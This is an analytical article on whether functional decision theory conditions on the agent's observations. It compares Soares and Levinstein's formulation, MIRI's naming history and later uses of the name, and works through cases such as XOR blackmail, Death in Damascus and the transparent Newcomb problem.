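Soares and Levinstein have an FDT agent maximize

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

Here s ranges over possible states of the world, and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in state s. The formula has no condition for what the agent has seen, so by riceissa's notational test it is updateless, like equation (4). But the test doesn't settle the question here, because the formulas for EDT and CDT, which weigh states by P(s | a) and P(s | do(Act = a)), have no such condition either. Followers of both theories normally condition on their observations, so the natural explanation is that P already includes what they have seen.

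If so, the FDT agent may be using the same kind of P. Soares and Levinstein describe P as the agent's degrees of confidence. When they explain Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus, they say that a CDT agent should update P even on the results of her own expected utility calculations. An FDT agent who started from such probabilities would have conditioned on her observations before intervening on her decision node.

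The revised version contains some evidence against this. In it, Soares and Levinstein list the agent's observations among the inputs to her algorithm, separately from P. They leave observations out of the node's name only because each decision problem specifies them. In the workshop version they wrote of an "input" without listing its parts. If P already contained the agent's observations, she would not need to input them again, but Soares and Levinstein never say whether P dates from before or after she makes those observations.

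Soares and Levinstein say that FDT is "structurally very much like" CDT, apart from the kind of dependence that counts. In a note to this remark in the workshop version, they add that the version they favour has a few more important differences, and they refer the reader to Dai's 2009 post. That post sets out UDT 1.0, not the later version that selects policies, so one of the differences they set aside is probably that their favoured version doesn't condition on observations. If so, the theory in the body of their paper is either updateful or neutral. They mention updatelessness only in the name of Dai's theory, and all they say about TDT is that FDT succeeds it.

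### Do the paper's cases depend on the answer?

Soares and Levinstein discuss eight dilemmas. They leave out Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and mechanical blackmail, the three dilemmas in which Yudkowsky and Soares's Fiona disagrees with both of her rivals. XOR blackmail, the letter about termites, is the only dilemma they keep in which the agent's choice affects what she sees.

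The workshop version argues in words that the agent should refuse to pay. The revised version adds a calculation over four states, in which the house does or doesn't have termites and the predictor does or doesn't send the letter. Because the calculation keeps the two states without a letter, the agent can't be one who intervenes and then conditions on the letter. She could still be one who conditions first, since that agent also keeps those states and refuses to pay. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether P includes the letter.

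In the other seven problems, the agent learns nothing useful before she chooses. One of these is Random Coin, which Soares and Levinstein take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and this time she can travel for free. She can also pay $1 to let a random coin pick the city. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it will land. She values her life at $1,000, so buying is worth $499 to an FDT agent, who expects to die otherwise. A CDT agent doesn't buy, because whatever he believes about Death's location, at least one of staying and fleeing looks worth $500 or more. Death gives the same warning in every case, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

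In Murder Lesion, which they take from Joyce, the agent has a gun aimed at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people both readier to shoot and certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting is worth 10 and not shooting is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein suppose that with probability y the agent acts automatically, and that otherwise she does what FDT recommends. A recommendation to shoot then adds

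(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

She shoots if y is below 1. Suppose she noticed that she was deliberating, and so could not be acting automatically. If she conditioned on that, the factor 1 − y would disappear and shooting would be worth 2, so she would still shoot.

Whether an agent updates could affect the verdict in Death in Damascus if the story specified whom Death warns. The web page *Death in Damascus* considers an agent who uses "the standard updateless form of logical decision theory". In logical decision theories, an agent chooses the output of a computation. When warned, this agent asks how Death decides whether to speak to someone. Death can't warn everyone who is about to die a natural death regardless of their policies, because some of them would respond by escaping.

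Suppose Damascus and Aleppo each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly rockslide tomorrow, independently of each other. The agent lives in Damascus and will stay there unless Death warns her, and Death warns people exactly when the warning would come true. If she would ignore a warning, she dies only if the rocks fall in Damascus, a chance of 0.1%. If she would flee, a rockslide in Aleppo means she is warned, goes there and dies, while a rockslide in Damascus alone means she gets no warning and dies at home. Her chance of dying is then almost 0.2%. An agent who doesn't condition on the warning therefore stays, even if she would pay a few dollars to spend her last day in Aleppo. An agent who holds the warning fixed expects to die in either city, so she goes to Aleppo. Followers of EDT also go to Aleppo, since they choose whichever city would make their last days more comfortable.

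### Why MIRI introduced the name

In its March 2017 announcement, MIRI describes FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". This suggests that FDT agents don't condition on observations. But in a note to the same passage, MIRI calls FDT an umbrella category "that makes fewer philosophical commitments than UDT" and adds that its researchers tend to hold additional commitments concerning "updatelessness and logical prior probability". The note implies that FDT itself is neutral about updating.

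MIRI may have had two kinds of updatelessness in mind. An agent could refuse to condition on the contents of a box but still condition on a theorem once she had proved it. Or she could refuse to condition even on theorems and keep using her logical prior, the probabilities she gave to mathematical statements before working them out. If the note is about the second kind of agent, it does not conflict with the remark about TDT. MIRI doesn't draw this distinction, though.

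A LessWrong reader noticed that the FDT paper didn't mention "UDT" and asked what in UDT needed fixing. The reply was that "FDT" named the central cluster of UDT-like theories and excluded similar ones such as TDT. People had applied "UDT" to several different approaches, and the new name was supposed to be less ambiguous and easier to explain to working decision theorists. It was also supposed to assume less, so that someone could accept FDT without accepting its proponents' ideas about updatelessness.

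This description is hard to apply. If FDT excludes TDT because TDT conditions on observations, then FDT requires some degree of updatelessness after all. If FDT doesn't require updatelessness, TDT must be excluded for some other reason, and the reply didn't give one.

Bensinger, Soares's colleague, suggested further reasons for the name: "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on, and "UDT 1.1" was clear but awkward to say. He had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among possible observers. On that account, UDT adds the claim that an agent needs only her decisions and a combined measure of probability and value, and that it makes no sense to ask what she should expect to experience. A separate name for FDT would let people assess it separately from that claim.

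Bensinger also said that Yudkowsky and Soares had introduced the theory in terms close to CDT because that was easier to explain, and that some people then began to use "FDT" only for the variants of UDT that resemble CDT. He found this confusing, since "FDT" was meant to name the larger family. In the narrower sense, FDT is a kind of UDT with causal-style graphs, so it is updateless by definition, but a family broader than UDT may include theories that aren't.

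### Dai and the FDT paper

Some readers thought the new name reflected a substantive disagreement. There was one, but it was about how an agent should reason about her output, not about updating. In a reply that Bensinger relayed, Soares said the theory wasn't called UDT, and Dai wasn't cited much, partly because Dai didn't endorse the paper's focus on "causal-graph-style counterpossible reasoning". Counterpossible reasoning is reasoning from an impossible supposition, here that a fixed function gives a different output. Soares recalled that Dai preferred to have the agent condition on her output, and that this was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

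Soares was speaking from memory and said he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth, but his account of the method matches what Dai wrote under riceissa's post. Soares added that he had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to include Dai's approach, but admitted that the paper emphasized other things.

Both men had published theories in which the agent does not condition on her observations, but they disagreed about how she should reason about what would happen if her output were different. The absence of "UDT" from the paper is therefore not evidence that FDT is updateful. The paper does cite Dai's 2009 post in a list of earlier work on similar ideas.

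### Uses of the name since 2023

Recent writers use the name in different ways, and the clearest definition of FDT as updateless comes from MacDermott and colleagues. Their FDT agent computes

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

where D̃ is her decision rule, which covers every observation she might make. They present FDT as a version of CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and she uses a logical notion of causation. She also doesn't condition on what she observes, and they say that it is this property, not the logical notion of causation, that makes her one-box when the boxes are transparent.

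This agent selects policies, so she follows the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's footnotes rather than equation (4). MacDermott and colleagues cite both early FDT papers for the theory, although Soares and Levinstein's formula leaves open whether the agent conditions on her observations. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* also uses the name for an updateless theory. It gives no formula, but it gives "take the Left box" as FDT's recommendation in MacAskill's Bomb.

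None of these recent writers defines FDT as updateful. The 2025 post about the guard and the inmate comes closest. Its writer says in the summary that FDT updates, but assumes the opposite when working through the case. MacDermott and colleagues separately list the version that updates, calling it "updateful FDT".

Philosophers more often leave the matter open. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, say that the equation for FDT looks just like the one for CDT:

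Σ Pr(K) · Σ Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

A is the act, C is the factors downstream of the agent's choice, and K is all the other factors. In CDT, "downstream" means downstream of the act, while in FDT it means downstream of the decision procedure, whether or not the influence is causal. Isaacs and Levinstein mention in a footnote that there are many versions of FDT, but say the differences don't matter for their purposes.

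They are nearly right about their main example. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. The captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain to choose the same way whenever he sees red. He now sees red.

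An EDT agent pays. If he is someone who pays, some red flashes come from the rigged device, so the one he sees is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein put his probability of torture at 90% if he doesn't pay and between 50% and 90% if he does. (Counting every flash equally gives about 87% if he pays.) They say an FDT agent keeps his dollar, because his decision procedure has no effect on the coin.

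The coin belongs to K, and its weight doesn't vary with the act, so their equation gives that verdict whether John's probability for tails is one half or has risen because he has seen red. The verdict would be wrong only for an FDT agent who set his decision node to "pay" and then conditioned on the red light, because he would reason as the EDT agent does. Even that depends on a disputed question about memory loss. On one view, which Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, John learns from seeing red only that he sees it at least once, in which case paying would not make torture seem less likely.

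For the transparent Newcomb problem, however, Isaacs and Levinstein's equation can give either verdict, because they do not specify which probabilities the agent should use. The contents of box B are downstream of the agent's decision procedure and so belong to C. If Pr already takes into account that the agent sees the million, box B is full whichever act she considers, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If Pr does not, a full box is likely only if she one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth far more.

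*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) can ignore updating because it concerns the smoking lesion and the standard Newcomb problem, where box B is opaque. Its criticism of FDT is about dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a predictor who works very differently from one who sorts people into categories and bases predictions on them. If the predictor does use categories, an FDT agent has no reason to see other people's choices as her own, and the argument that one-boxers end up richer counts against FDT as much as against CDT.

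Forum writers also use the name for a family of theories. In a LessWrong discussion, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a participant says that many accomplished philosophers accept "some flavor of FDT". One can't tell from that phrase what those philosophers would do in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### Opposite verdicts in one conversation

The exchange between people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy that Bensinger posted in August 2021 is ambiguous about whether FDT is updateless. In his introductory notes, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *MIRI/Open Philanthropy exchange on decision theory*, he writes that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because TDT fails on problems such as counterfactual mugging, where TDT agents refuse to pay. This implies that an FDT agent pays the $100. Demski, a participant from MIRI, says in the conversation that FDT "may or may not be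 updateless" and that updateful FDT is basically TDT. An updateful FDT agent would refuse to pay the $100.

Demski was answering Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, who had asked for a case where FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. If FDT can be updateful, counterfactual mugging is such a case, because an updateless EDT agent pays and an updateful FDT agent does not. If FDT is updateless, both agents pay, and Carlsmith would need a case where the verdict depends on the kind of dependence the agent counts. Carlsmith's colleague Nick Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion, but added that he hadn't thought about whether updateless EDT handles it differently from ordinary EDT. Demski objected to comparing FDT with updateless EDT, because he took updateless EDT to be a specific theory and FDT to be a framework for theories "in the MIRI style".
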